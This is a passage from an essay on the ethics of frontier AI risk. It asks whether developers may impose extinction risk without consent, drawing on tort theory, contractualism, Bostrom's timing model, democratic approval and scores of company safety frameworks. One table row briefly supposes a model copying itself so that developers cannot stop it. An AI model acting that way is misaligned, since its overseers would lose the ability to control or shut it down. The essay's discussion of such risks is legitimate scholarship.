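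Shoppers may not know or intend any of this, but Shrader-Frechette thinks they have a duty to find out. Since they cannot realistically withdraw from the economy, she says, they should make up for their unfair gains by working to reform it. She disputes the reply that growth has made everyone better off, including the victims of pollution, arguing that the poorest Americans suffer most from pollution and have gained least from growth. She adds that paying people does not entitle medical researchers to expose them to serious known harms.

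Her argument is weak where she says that people who benefit from an injustice have "therefore" contributed to it. A boy whose aunt gives him a cheap shirt benefits from the sweatshop that made it without contributing anything. Her argument also assumes that the pollution is unjust, so it cannot prove that AI developers act wrongly. Frontier AI risk differs from factory smoke because extinction would kill rich and poor alike. The risk is unfair mainly in relation to AI's benefits, since a farmer in Malawi without electricity faces the same chance of extinction as a software engineer in Seattle but benefits far less.

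However, if developers wrong people by imposing the risk, paying customers have more reason to object than anyone else outside the companies, because their money helps fund the work that creates the risk. In that case, the novelist who protests while keeping her subscription is doing roughly what Shrader-Frechette thinks a beneficiary should do.

### Sharing risks as drivers do

People in a town put up with a motorist's driving partly because he puts up with theirs. He does not need a waiver from everyone, nor does he have to show that they owe him anything. The legal philosopher Charles Fried described this in *An Anatomy of Values* (1970) as a risk pool. By living among other people, each person contributes to a common pool of risk and may draw on it for purposes that are serious enough. For example, someone may impose a small risk to visit a friend and a larger one to rush a sick child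 to hospital.

An AI developer also draws on the pool of risks that people impose on one another, but it draws far more than anyone else. Dividing America's roughly 40,000 yearly road deaths equally among its 240 million drivers gives each driver about one six-thousandth of a death a year. Suppose frontier AI gives everyone in the world a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, and one developer accounts for a tenth of that risk. On average, that developer would cause 820,000 deaths a year, about five billion times as many as one driver. Although the developer can say that curing diseases is a much more serious purpose than visiting a friend, no ordinary person could ever impose a comparable risk in return, so the developer and the public are not taking roughly equal risks with each other.

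Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, uses a similar idea to explain who should pay for accidents. On his view, a victim may recover damages if someone exposed her to a risk greater than, and different in kind from, those she imposed on him. Two pilots flying in the same area endanger each other equally, so neither owes the other anything for a collision unless one was careless. A pilot whose plane falls on a house must pay even if he was careful, because the homeowner never endangered him. English courts made a landowner pay when water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. Fletcher thinks the result should have been different if the flood had happened in textile country, where mills, dams and reservoirs were common.

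Google and OpenAI are like the two pilots, and most other people are like the homeowner. But Fletcher accepts that society may often need some people to bear more risk than others, and he treats compensation as a substitute for the equal security they have lost. A developer could therefore accept his theory and keep training models, as long as it paid for any harm it caused. Compensation is a sensible remedy for a leaked medical record, but not for human extinction.

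In *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, Hurd (2003) argues that if the unfairness in Fletcher's theory lies in enjoying an activity that puts others at unequal risk, it exists whether or not an accident follows. The theory therefore implies that people "should be taxed for risks, not sued for harms", which Hurd considers an objection because tort law awards damages only after harm has occurred. For frontier AI, taxing risks would be better than suing for harms, since developers would pay while people were still alive to receive the money. But no developer could afford to compensate everyone for a 1% chance of death.

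Hurd also reads Fletcher as saying that people who impose equal risks on one another give a "moral waiver" of their right to damages. This is the best support for the idea that a beneficiary has lost her standing to complain. If two men race each other down a mountain road and collide, neither can complain that the other was speeding. Each has waived his right because he imposed the same risk on the other, not because he enjoyed the race. The novelist imposes no comparable risk on an AI developer by using a chatbot to correct her punctuation.

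Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no convincing moral reason to care whether risks are equal, and gives more weight to who could have avoided the risk and who gets the benefits. Keating's *Distributive and Corrective Justice* (2000) likewise makes the fair division of burdens and benefits central to the law of accidents. Avoidability counts against developers, because they can decide not to build a system, while the farmer in Malawi can do nothing to escape the risk. Whether the division of benefits also counts against them depends on how widely the gains spread.

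### Hansson's rule

Sven Ove Hansson's theory centres on benefits to the person at risk. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) starts from a right not to be put at risk and looks for the conditions under which others may override it. If total benefits only had to exceed total risks, a factory could endanger its neighbours for the profit of people far away. But requiring each risk to benefit everyone exposed to it would rule out traffic, because you gain nothing from a stranger's car journey.

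Hansson allows risks that people share, such as those of driving, when everyone exposed to them gains from the arrangement. He extends this to exchanges of different risks. You may bear the risk from a nearby factory whose product you never use, while someone else bears the risk from a factory that makes something you buy. But such a system could give all the dangerous jobs to a lower class whose members were barely better off than they would be outside society. Hansson therefore permits exposing a person to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

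Driving can meet this condition fairly well, since even a pedestrian who has never owned a car relies on ambulances and delivery vans. The table compares driving with frontier AI, again assuming that the catastrophe in the experts' 21.5% estimate would kill a million people.

| | Driving | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposes the risk | Drivers, largely on one another | A few companies, on everyone |
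| Who gains | Drivers, passengers and nearly everyone who buys goods | Owners and staff most of all, and other people to very different degrees |
| Expected deaths worldwide each year | About 1.2 million | 43,000 from a 21.5% chance of catastrophe within five years, or 3.3 million from a 3% chance of extinction this century |
| Largest likely loss in one event | A few dozen deaths | Everyone |
| Whether people can recover from the loss | Survivors can claim damages and change the rules | Perhaps after a catastrophe, but not after extinction |

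Developers have a good argument based on expected deaths. If the worst AI could do were to kill a million people, driving would cause nearly thirty times as many expected deaths, and hardly anyone wants to ban cars. A critic who counts only expected deaths should worry more about driving than about AI, unless she thinks extinction is a real possibility.

But averages are a much better guide to driving than to AI. Hansson describes a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Because accidents are numerous, chance variations largely cancel out, and compulsory belts will save about 100 lives a year. The region can watch the figures and change its rules if they do not work. Hansson argues that some losses, such as a nuclear war, are too large to average out, however many decisions people consider together. Extinction caused by AI would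 be another such loss.

A developer could still say that frontier AI belongs to a much larger system, in which people have long put up with risks from one another's inventions in return for vaccines, electric light and much longer lives. Almost everybody is better off in that system than outside it. But vaccines have done so much good that, in this comparison, they could outweigh almost any added danger. Hansson himself warns that the way people group decisions can affect the outcome. A fairer comparison is between the system with frontier AI risk and the same system with less of that risk or none.

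The result of that comparison varies with age. A ten-year-old American has roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of dying this year. If frontier AI adds a 1 in 1,000 risk of death this year, she is worse off for now even if AI prevents every other death at her age. An eighty-year-old has about a 1 in 20 chance of dying within the year, so AI medicine would offset the same added risk by preventing one in fifty deaths at that age.

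The girl may also need the cures that AI makes possible when she is old, but she can wait for them. If slower development reduced the risk and delayed the cures by ten years, she would probably gain, while the eighty-year-old might die before they arrived. To satisfy Hansson's rule, a developer would have to show the girl that the whole arrangement, including its present speed, is fair to her and leaves her better off, however much the older woman gains.

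## Agreement people would give or ought to give

No developer has asked the ten-year-old or the eighty-year-old to accept the risk, and they might give different answers if asked. Some philosophers think a risk can still be permissible if each person exposed to it would have had good reason to accept it beforehand. A developer who argues this way appeals to hypothetical consent, much as Posner did when he argued that rational people would agree to efficient rules. A developer could also argue, more boldly, that people ought to agree and that a wrongful refusal would not count.

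### A vaccine for a million children

The idea that people need only have reason to accept a risk comes mainly from contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon. On Scanlon's view, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and different people's objections cannot be added together. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) gives the example of choosing between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. Ann's claim is stronger than any one of theirs, so we should save her however many of them there are.

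This is harder to apply when nobody knows who will suffer. Johann Frick works out an answer in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), using a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. In Rüger's version of the case, we can produce only one of three:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of the child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
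- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but does nothing for 1,000 others, and we already know who they are.

Frick's theory, ex ante contractualism, compares people's prospects before anyone acts. A complaint about a 0.1% chance of death is a thousandth as strong as a complaint about certain death. Suppose that a life in full health is worth 10 to a child, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives her 8, and Vaccine 2 gives her

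0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99

Anyone who cared only about this child would choose Vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. About a thousand of them will probably die, but we can say that we did what was best for each one, given what we knew. We could not say that of the thousand children whom Vaccine 3 is certain not to protect, so Frick rejects Vaccine 3 even though its expected number of deaths is the same as Vaccine 2's.

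Ex post contractualism is based instead on the complaints people will have once the harm has happened. Some child will almost certainly die if we choose Vaccine 2, and death is worse than a paralysed leg, so this theory favours Vaccine 1. Aaron James, who also defends the ex ante view, objects that under the ex post view "complaints of death will always carry the day" (quoted in Endörfer 2025, *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*). Aircraft debris will sooner or later badly injure somebody on the ground, so the ex post view seems to forbid flying.

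Rüger thinks contractualists should still reject Frick's theory. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You must let him shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose thick glass will deflect the bullets but shatter and disfigure the people behind it. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualism requires you to spare her, because she has far more to lose than anyone else. But suppose the boxes are opaque, and not even the hostages know who is in which. If death is worth 0, a disfigured life 9.5 and an unharmed life 10, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Ex ante contractualism then requires you to let one hostage die, and Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make that difference.

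Frick's defenders can answer that each hostage, thinking only of herself, would want you to choose that way. But this answer works only if everyone has the same prospects. An AI developer who wants to use it must show that frontier AI is a good gamble for each person alive.

### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his early warnings about extinction from AI, has made the fullest case that developing superintelligence is a good gamble for most people now alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette and likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass. The operation might kill her at once, but without it she will probably die within months. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is on course to die too.

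In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence worked, it could cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that launching it kills everyone immediately. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the 40, the limit falls to 33%.

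Bostrom grants that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, so some of his later models give each extra year less weight than the one before. But the degree of caution he takes from health economics would lower the 97% limit only to about 93%.

Other models allow for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Suppose launching today would carry a 50% risk and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Under Bostrom's basic formula, the best choice is then to wait a little over nine years and launch with the risk still at about 19%. After that, the average person would lose more from another year's chance of dying of something else than she would gain from another year of safety work. In practice, he advises reaching the capability quickly and being ready to pause briefly before full deployment, though he says the analysis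 does not by itself support any particular policy.

The surgery comparison corrects a mistake in the roulette comparison, because people who refuse to play roulette are safe, whereas people who do without superintelligence still die. But life expectancy is a poor test of what people would accept. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that *x* could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, and nobody could tell in advance who would survive. Each person's life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Ex ante contractualists who measured people's prospects by life expectancy would have to tell nearly eight billion victims that the launch had been in their interest. This is Rüger's objection on a far larger scale, and here it is much harder to believe that the victims would have wanted the launch.

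### Eight years left or sixty

An average of 40 years also hides a conflict between people. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone now and a 90% chance that it gives everyone five extra years of life. Someone with *L* years left can expect 0.9 × (*L* + 5) years.

| Years left without the gamble | Expected years with it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.7 | +3.7 |
| 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 60 | 58.5 | −1.5 |
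| 80 | 76.5 | −3.5 |

If a man with eight years left to live and a woman with sixty both want to live as long as possible, he should accept the gamble on AI and she should refuse it, even if they agree about the odds. If the gamble were surgery, each could choose separately. With AI, he cannot take the gamble without making her take it too.

Bostrom recognises this conflict. He says that old, sick or poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner than healthy and comfortable people, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. He suspects that people's concerns for each other roughly cancel out, since an old man might prefer to wait for his granddaughter's sake while she might want to hurry for his.

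Frick calls cases like this "competitive at the ex ante stage", because even before anything has happened, some people can expect to lose. Ex ante contractualism then compares the strongest complaint on each side. If we refuse the gamble, a man about to die loses the prospect of almost 4.5 years, while if we take it, a newborn with 80 years left loses an expected 3.5. Measured in expected years, the dying man's complaint is stronger, so the theory would permit the gamble. At a 12% risk, the newborn would lose 5.2 expected years and the dying man could gain at most 4.4, so the theory would forbid the gamble.

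This may settle the conflict fairly, but it isn't agreement. At a 10% risk, the woman with sixty years left still has no reason of her own to want the gamble. Contractualists can only tell her that she can't reasonably reject it, because someone else has more to lose if she does.

Endörfer thinks the ex ante view also treats people badly once they have been harmed. Suppose Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, lives under a flight path. He and ten million others each face a one in a million chance, over a lifetime, of being hit by debris. A piece of a plane hits Jeb and he loses an arm. Full compensation would be $500,000, but beforehand a promise of it was worth only 50 cents to each person at risk. A risk-neutral farmer should therefore have preferred a dollar in advance and no compensation later. Endörfer finds it callous to tell the injured Jeb that a dollar he received earlier was his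 compensation.

One reply is that people would still have a duty to help Jeb. Endörfer answers that this help would be worth either about $500,000 or much less. If it were worth about $500,000, even ex post contractualists could permit flying, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage. If it were worth much less, the callousness would remain. He prefers the ex post view, which can allow planes because airlines can compensate the people they injure.

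Switching to the ex post view helps less with extinction than with falling debris. With ten million people under the flight paths, debris is almost certain to hit someone, so the ex post view counts the injury in full. But a 10% chance that everyone dies leaves a 90% chance that nobody does, and Endörfer accepts that even ex post contractualists might discount a harm that will probably not happen to anyone. The two views could then imply much the same verdict on extinction, and the victims could not be compensated under either.

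### Different attitudes to risk

Two people with the same number of years left may still disagree about whether to take a gamble. In *Contractualism and risk preferences* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2020), Tobey Scharding objects that contractualists who set a single limit on acceptable risk ignore such differences, so some people could reasonably reject the limit. Scharding proposes working out a population's average attitude to risk and permitting only risks below it.

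Averaging can still expose cautious people to more risk than they would accept. Suppose three neighbours would accept at most a 0%, a 1% and a 5% chance of death in return for some benefit. Their average is 2%, so Scharding's rule would permit a risk of 1.9%, which the first two would refuse.

Häggström explains that in 2023 Scott Aaronson used the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of AI progress. Aaronson treated it as a matter of individual judgement and put his own at 2%. Häggström says only that his own figure is far below the present risk. He notes that even a one in a million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, though he doubts that multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses is enough to settle the matter.

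Aaronson's 2% limit is one man's answer, and a developer can't treat it as anyone else's. It is also much stricter than the limit a life-expectancy calculation would give. If AI offered everyone five more years, a man with eight years left would gain on average from any risk below 38%, and a woman with sixty left from any risk below 7.7%. Aaronson set his limit lower than both, even though he was weighing much larger benefits than five years of life.

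Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that most people would accept anything like the risks in Bostrom's tables. He expects that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth taking to live to 1,000, would not name even 1% and would more likely find the question absurd. Many people also care about future generations, whom Bostrom leaves out. Häggström considers it paternalistic to reply that such people are confused and that the calculation reveals what they really want. He does not reject all paternalism, but he rejects the kind that offers people very long lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

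A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* similarly objected that the paper assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. The reply was that a view limited to the interests of living people might be one part of a more plausible whole, and that the parts are worth studying separately. That is a reasonable way to do research, but a person deciding whether to accept a risk considers everything she cares about, so we cannot infer her decision from a calculation that covers only part of it.

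### The patient's answer

Häggström also complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". The omission stands out because Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if he is right that a bypass would add ten years to her life. Häggström rejects an individual veto, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

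Bostrom could reply that he was asking when an operation would be good for the patient, not who may decide to perform it. He would be right, and patients do need that information before they choose. But this means that the surgery comparison, however apt, can only give people a reason to grant a developer permission.

The vaccine example has a similar limit. Choosing Vaccine 2 seems obviously permissible partly because the patients are children, who cannot decide for themselves and will all die if we do nothing. If the patients were a million adults, a doctor could offer each of them the vaccine, and anyone who preferred to risk the virus could refuse. Adults exposed to frontier AI risk can also form a view about it, but they have no way to refuse the risk.

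### When refusing is wrong

In *Normative consent and authority*, the philosopher David Estlund argues that a refusal to consent can be void, just as consent is void when someone gives it at gunpoint. Suppose a plane has crashed and a flight attendant who is organising help for the injured tells an unhurt passenger to do as she says. The passenger replies that he does not accept her authority. Estlund thinks that because it is wrong of the passenger to refuse, he is under her authority anyway, just as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent.

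Most citizens have never refused their government's authority, because nobody has asked them to accept it. One could object that a refusal that never took place cannot be wrongful. Estlund replies that a person who would have been wrong to refuse would have come under authority whichever answer she gave, so it is hard to see how she could escape it merely because nobody asked.

A developer might use this reply to argue that if people ought to accept frontier AI risk for the sake of everyone AI could cure, it would not matter that no developer had asked them.

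Edmundson (2011) thinks normative consent has too few of the virtues of real consent to explain why people should obey the state. One virtue it plainly lacks is control. A person who gives real consent could have refused or set conditions, but the passenger must do the same thing whatever he answers.

Estlund has a good answer to another objection, that the passenger must help the injured anyway, so pretending he consented adds nothing. The passenger had no duty to fetch bandages from row 12 until the attendant told him to. He did have a duty to let her direct him, and accepting somebody's direction is something people do by consenting.

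That answer does not help an AI developer, who wants permission to endanger people rather than authority to direct them. When a person's body is at stake, a refusal clearly counts even if it is wrong to refuse. In *McFall v. Shimp* (1978), a man dying of a bone marrow disease asked a Pennsylvania court to order his cousin, the only suitable donor his family had found, to give him marrow. The judge called the cousin's refusal morally indefensible but would not order him to submit. If the judge was right, the cousin did wrong by refusing but still had a right not to have his marrow taken without his consent.

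The developer would also have to show that people have a duty to accept the risk. This is plausible when the risk is tiny. If a one in a billion chance of death for each of us would cure Alzheimer's disease, someone who refused would be selfish. But hardly anyone thinks people have a duty to give a stranger a kidney, and the 10% gamble is more than 150 times as dangerous as donating one. AI might save far more people than one kidney does, which strengthens the case for accepting some risk. Still, someone who would not accept a 10% chance of death for herself and her children in return for five more years for everybody has not obviously done anything wrong.

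### A claim nobody has given up

A libertarian will say that all these arguments are irrelevant. People lose a claim by waiving it, and a person who would have waived her claim has not done so, just as Dworkin's homeowner still owns her house after a buyer thinks of an offer she would have accepted. On this view, even the man with eight years left keeps his claim until he gives it up, however much he would gain from the gamble.

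Contractualists can accept this, because they say that a risk can be justified to a person without her consent, and that what she would have agreed to is part of the justification. They do not say that she has waived anything. Suppose an unconscious woman needs a blood transfusion and her doctor knows that she would refuse it on religious grounds. Most people think he should not give it to her, although it would save her life. If he knew that she would welcome it, he should go ahead. She has said nothing in either case, so what she would have said must matter in its own right.

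Hypothetical consent matters most when a patient is unconscious and cannot speak. If she wakes up, the doctor has to ask her, and her answer replaces his guess. Most people exposed to frontier AI risk can answer for themselves, but a developer could never get a yes from all of them. A strict libertarian would conclude that the developer may not impose the risk. Anyone less strict could let the developer try to justify it without consent. But the developer could not justify it to a woman with sixty years left to live by appealing to her own life expectancy, because the gamble would shorten it by a year and a half, so she would need to be offered a better reason.

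## Votes and governments as a source of consent

A developer who cannot get everyone's consent might seek the consent of a majority instead. Governments approve airports and power stations over the objections of some people who live nearby, and most people accept that governments may do this. If a vote could waive the claims of those who lose it, a developer would need a government's approval rather than the individual consent of eight billion people.

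### A veto for everyone or for no one

Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent does not carry over from medicine to large engineering projects. A patient can refuse an operation without preventing others from having it, but if each resident of a valley could veto a dam, a single refusal would stop it for everybody. Without a veto, some residents will live with a danger they never agreed to. Hansson, whom Häggström quotes, thinks nobody should call that informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

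The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed letting a group of representatives consent on behalf of people with similar interests and similar exposure to the risk. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, replies that Martin and Schinzinger do not make clear whether the representatives must be unanimous. If unanimity is required, any one representative can block the project. If a majority is enough, the result is doubtfully still informed consent.

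Hansson also objects that asking for consent only lets the public accept or refuse a finished proposal. For example, a developer that asks people to approve a new model has already decided to build a general-purpose system instead of one that only designs drugs. People who would have preferred the drug system cannot get it by answering yes or no.

### What an election can settle

Häggström also rejects an individual veto, but he wants AI companies to get the population's collective consent before going ahead, through elections where AI risk is at the centre of the campaigns and voters are well informed about it. He would want this even if the companies' plans succeeded, because success would still upset the labour market and transform society. In August 2025, he thought the world had neither such campaigns nor such voters.

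Ordinary elections settle many questions at once. Suppose a candidate who wants faster AI development wins with 52% of the vote, but a third of her voters chose her for her health policy and dislike her views on AI. If all her opponent's voters also dislike those views, about 65% of voters oppose her AI policy, even though her victory seems to show that most people support it.

A referendum would let people vote on AI separately from health policy, but approving one model would not cover the next, and a country could hardly vote on each release. Voters could instead set a limit, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction over ten years, and leave a regulator to judge whether each model stays below it. But nobody knows how to measure that risk, so voters would depend on the regulator's estimate.

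It is also hard to choose the right time for a vote. Van de Poel describes a dilemma identified by David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology. While a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, they may depend on it too much to change it easily. A referendum on frontier AI in 2016 would have asked people about systems that nobody could describe. If governments wait until hospitals, banks and armies rely on AI, voters may no longer be able to refuse it without serious harm.

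### The parallel with geoengineering

Häggström thinks the closest comparison to advanced AI may be geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate to counter climate change. For example, a government might spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This would affect everyone on Earth, and nobody could opt out.

In *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016), Pak-Hang Wong considers three ways people might consent to geoengineering. One is explicit consent, but Wong thinks it is practically impossible to get this from everyone affected. It is also unclear how consent could be voluntary when people cannot opt out, or informed when scientists are deeply uncertain about the effects.

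Officials might instead infer consent from what people accept elsewhere, just as a developer might argue that people who put up with the dangers of cars have accepted a similar danger from AI. Wong objects that this assumes experts can measure very different dangers on a single scale, and that people's values stay the same over time and across settings. Inferring consent this way would also let experts decide for other people by announcing what those people had already accepted. Wong's third possibility is hypothetical consent, but he doubts that people with very different ideas of a good life could agree on the conditions for it.

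Wong does not choose among the three, because he thinks the choice depends on a person's view of democracy. Those who insist on explicit consent tend to favour participatory democracy, in which a decision is legitimate only if the people subject to it have taken part in making it. Someone who favours representative democracy may think it enough that people would accept the institutions that decide. Wong discusses one such view, from Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, who hold that a decision on geoengineering is legitimate if the institutions that make it are legitimate, represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights.

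A libertarian will emphasize the requirement to respect moral rights. Wong distinguishes the legitimacy of a decision from the justification owed to each person who bears the risk, and he concentrates on legitimacy. If an elected parliament approves a dangerous AI model after a fair debate, a citizen may have a duty not to sabotage the model, but she may still have a claim against its developer for endangering her.

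### Approval for an experiment on society

Van de Poel treats democratic approval as only one of several things that a risky technology needs. Since laboratory tests cannot reveal everything a new technology will do, he regards its introduction as an experiment on society. He adapted sixteen conditions from three codes for research on human beings, including the Nuremberg Code, which was written after the Nazis' experiments on people. The table groups the conditions by aim and adds a difficulty that frontier AI raises for each group.

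| Aim | Van de Poel's conditions | A difficulty for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Try other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor the effects; be able and willing to stop; contain the risks; scale up gradually; stay flexible; protect society's resilience | Developers may be unable to stop a model that has copied itself |
| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what | Several rival companies create the risk together |
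| Respecting autonomy | Inform people; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let people influence the experiment; let them withdraw | Nobody can withdraw from a risk of extinction |
| Justice | Protect vulnerable people; share dangers and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or, if that is impossible, compensate for it | Nobody can reverse an extinction or compensate its victims |

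Van de Poel recognises that collective approval could lead to a tyranny of the majority, in which a few people make unacceptable sacrifices for everyone else. He relies on the other conditions for autonomy and justice to prevent this. These conditions work reasonably well for a sunscreen containing nanoparticles, since anyone who distrusts it can buy another brand. With frontier AI, people can neither withdraw nor count on compensation, so a vote would have to justify the risk without two of the safeguards against a tyranny of the majority.

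Developers can say that they meet the condition about scaling up gradually, because they release models one at a time and correct the faults they find. This helps, but only with mistakes that people survive. Van de Poel also warns that dramatic, unlikely scenarios can distract from more important problems, and gives the example of "grey goo", in which tiny robots copy themselves until they consume the planet. A developer might put extinction from AI in the same category, but even the forecasters who gave one of the lower estimates put its probability at roughly 3% this century.

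### Outvoting a dissenter

Suppose a town of 1,000 people votes 600 to 400 to let a company test a dangerous machine in the main square. A libertarian will say that only the 600 who voted yes have waived their claims against being put at risk. One resident cannot waive her neighbour's claim, and it is hard to see how 600 residents could do so together.

Nozick made a similar point with a story about a slave whose master treats him better and better. The master eventually lets his 10,000 other slaves vote on what this slave may do, and in the end they count his vote along with their own. Nozick asks at what stage the man stopped being a slave.

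Democrats can reply with Locke's argument that people who form a political community each agree to accept the majority's decisions, because a body that needed unanimity could hardly ever act. On this view, the 400 consented to the procedure and must accept its result. But few people have ever agreed to join a political community, and Locke also limited what the majority may do. He argued that people can't give a government more power than they have over themselves, and that they have no right to destroy their own lives, so a government has no arbitrary power over its people's lives.

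Locke thought a sergeant could order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, because the safety of the whole country may depend on obedience. A Lockean government might similarly expose people to a grave risk from AI to protect them from something worse. This argument could justify the risk if Aaronson is right about the dangers AI might avert, but not if the government only wanted faster economic growth.

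Another democratic reply is that a vote gives each person an equal say, whether or not everyone consents to the result. The townspeople disagree about the machine, but they all have to live with the same decision. If one woman's refusal stops the test, she decides for the other 999, including a sick man who hoped the machine would cure him.

The libertarian can answer that the woman is not harming the sick man by refusing to let others endanger her. This answer is strong when the danger is grave, but if it applied to every slight danger, the town could never build a road. Defenders of majority rule mostly agree that a majority may not vote to take somebody's kidney. The two sides must therefore decide whether frontier AI risk is more like the danger from a road or the loss of a kidney.

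Losing a vote is also easier to accept when the losers can later try to reverse the result. People who voted against a road can campaign to close it, and some of its supporters may join them if it proves dangerous. But if a majority accepts a risk of extinction and humanity dies out, nobody will be left to reverse the decision.

### People who have no vote

The winner of the 2024 American presidential election received about 77 million votes, from less than 1% of the people an AI catastrophe could kill. Even if every American had voted for him, about 96% of humanity would have had no say. If France voted to test a bomb upwind of Belgium, nobody would think the Belgians had consented.

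Governments could approve frontier AI by treaty, which would include many more people. But some of those governments do not hold free elections, and a ruler who imprisons critics cannot claim to pass on their consent. Häggström's demand that a solid majority of the world's population agree would be fairer to people abroad, but no existing institution could hold such a vote.

About three in ten people alive today are under 18, and few of them can vote. Parents can vote with their children in mind, but a father who supports AI to save his business is not deciding for his daughter's sake. Children also tend to have the most years to lose. In the earlier example of a 10% chance of extinction in return for five extra years of life, the man with eight years left could vote for the gamble, while the newborn who would lose by it has no vote.

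People who are not yet born cannot be represented in the way children are, because nobody can ask them anything or learn what they want. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, discusses heritable genetic changes and argues that it is confused to speak of future people consenting to what we do now. They cannot consent today because they do not exist, so it makes no sense to complain that they have failed to. They cannot consent later either, because consent has to come before the act it permits. If a thief takes your property, your later approval does not turn the theft into a loan. Gunderson thinks such approval is more like forgiveness.

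Gunderson also rejects consenting on behalf of future people. A relative can decide for an unconscious woman based on what she would have wanted, but nobody knows what people will value in a few centuries. Even a better memory, which might seem useful to anyone, could be unwelcome to someone who has things they would rather forget.

Gunderson concludes that future people have no right against being treated without their consent, so the lack of consent is no reason to ban genetic engineering. A developer could say the same about AI, but would still need a reason to think it is permitted to endanger future people. Babies cannot consent either, yet a company that buries leaking poison under a nursery wrongs the babies who sleep there, even if it buried the poison before they were born. Gunderson thinks we should protect future people's capacity to reason and act morally, whatever they turn out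 to want. Voters can take that capacity into account, but they cannot waive a claim on behalf of people who do not yet exist. If AI causes extinction, those people will never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether that would wrong anyone.

### What AI companies have asked the public

Before building anything, companies could at least ask people how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes planning as the stage at which an organisation decides whom to involve and how much risk to accept.

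At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion covers consultation about acceptable risk. To score well on it, a company needed both a structured process for seeking the public's views and rules about when it must consult regulators.

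| Company | Consulting the public or regulators on acceptable risk | Describing the most risk it would accept | Whole framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 25% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| G42 | 0% | 25% | 24% |
| Meta | 0% | 75% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 0% | 25% | 18% |
| xAI | 0% | 50% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 10% | 16% |
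| Magic | 0% | 25% | 11% |
| Naver | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 10% | 8% |

Google DeepMind got its 10% for referring to research and to information that companies share in industry forums, neither of which involves asking the public. The other eleven companies scored zero.

The companies have also given the public little to approve. OpenAI counts the death or grave injury of thousands of people as severe harm, but according to Stelling and colleagues, its framework does not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept, so a voter could not tell from it whether the company's limit was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

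These scores measure what companies promise in writing. A company may do more than it promises, but it could hardly consult the public without people knowing. The evaluation covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes a 2016 New Yorker interview in which Sam Altman said that OpenAI was working on a way for "wide swaths of the world" to choose members of a new board that would help govern the company. His reason was that if he were not involved, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him.

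OpenAI never held the election, and its board, according to Truthdig, consists of Altman and a small group that includes technology and finance executives, a retired general and a computer scientist. In 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for how AI systems should behave, but the experiments did not let anyone decide whether to build those systems.

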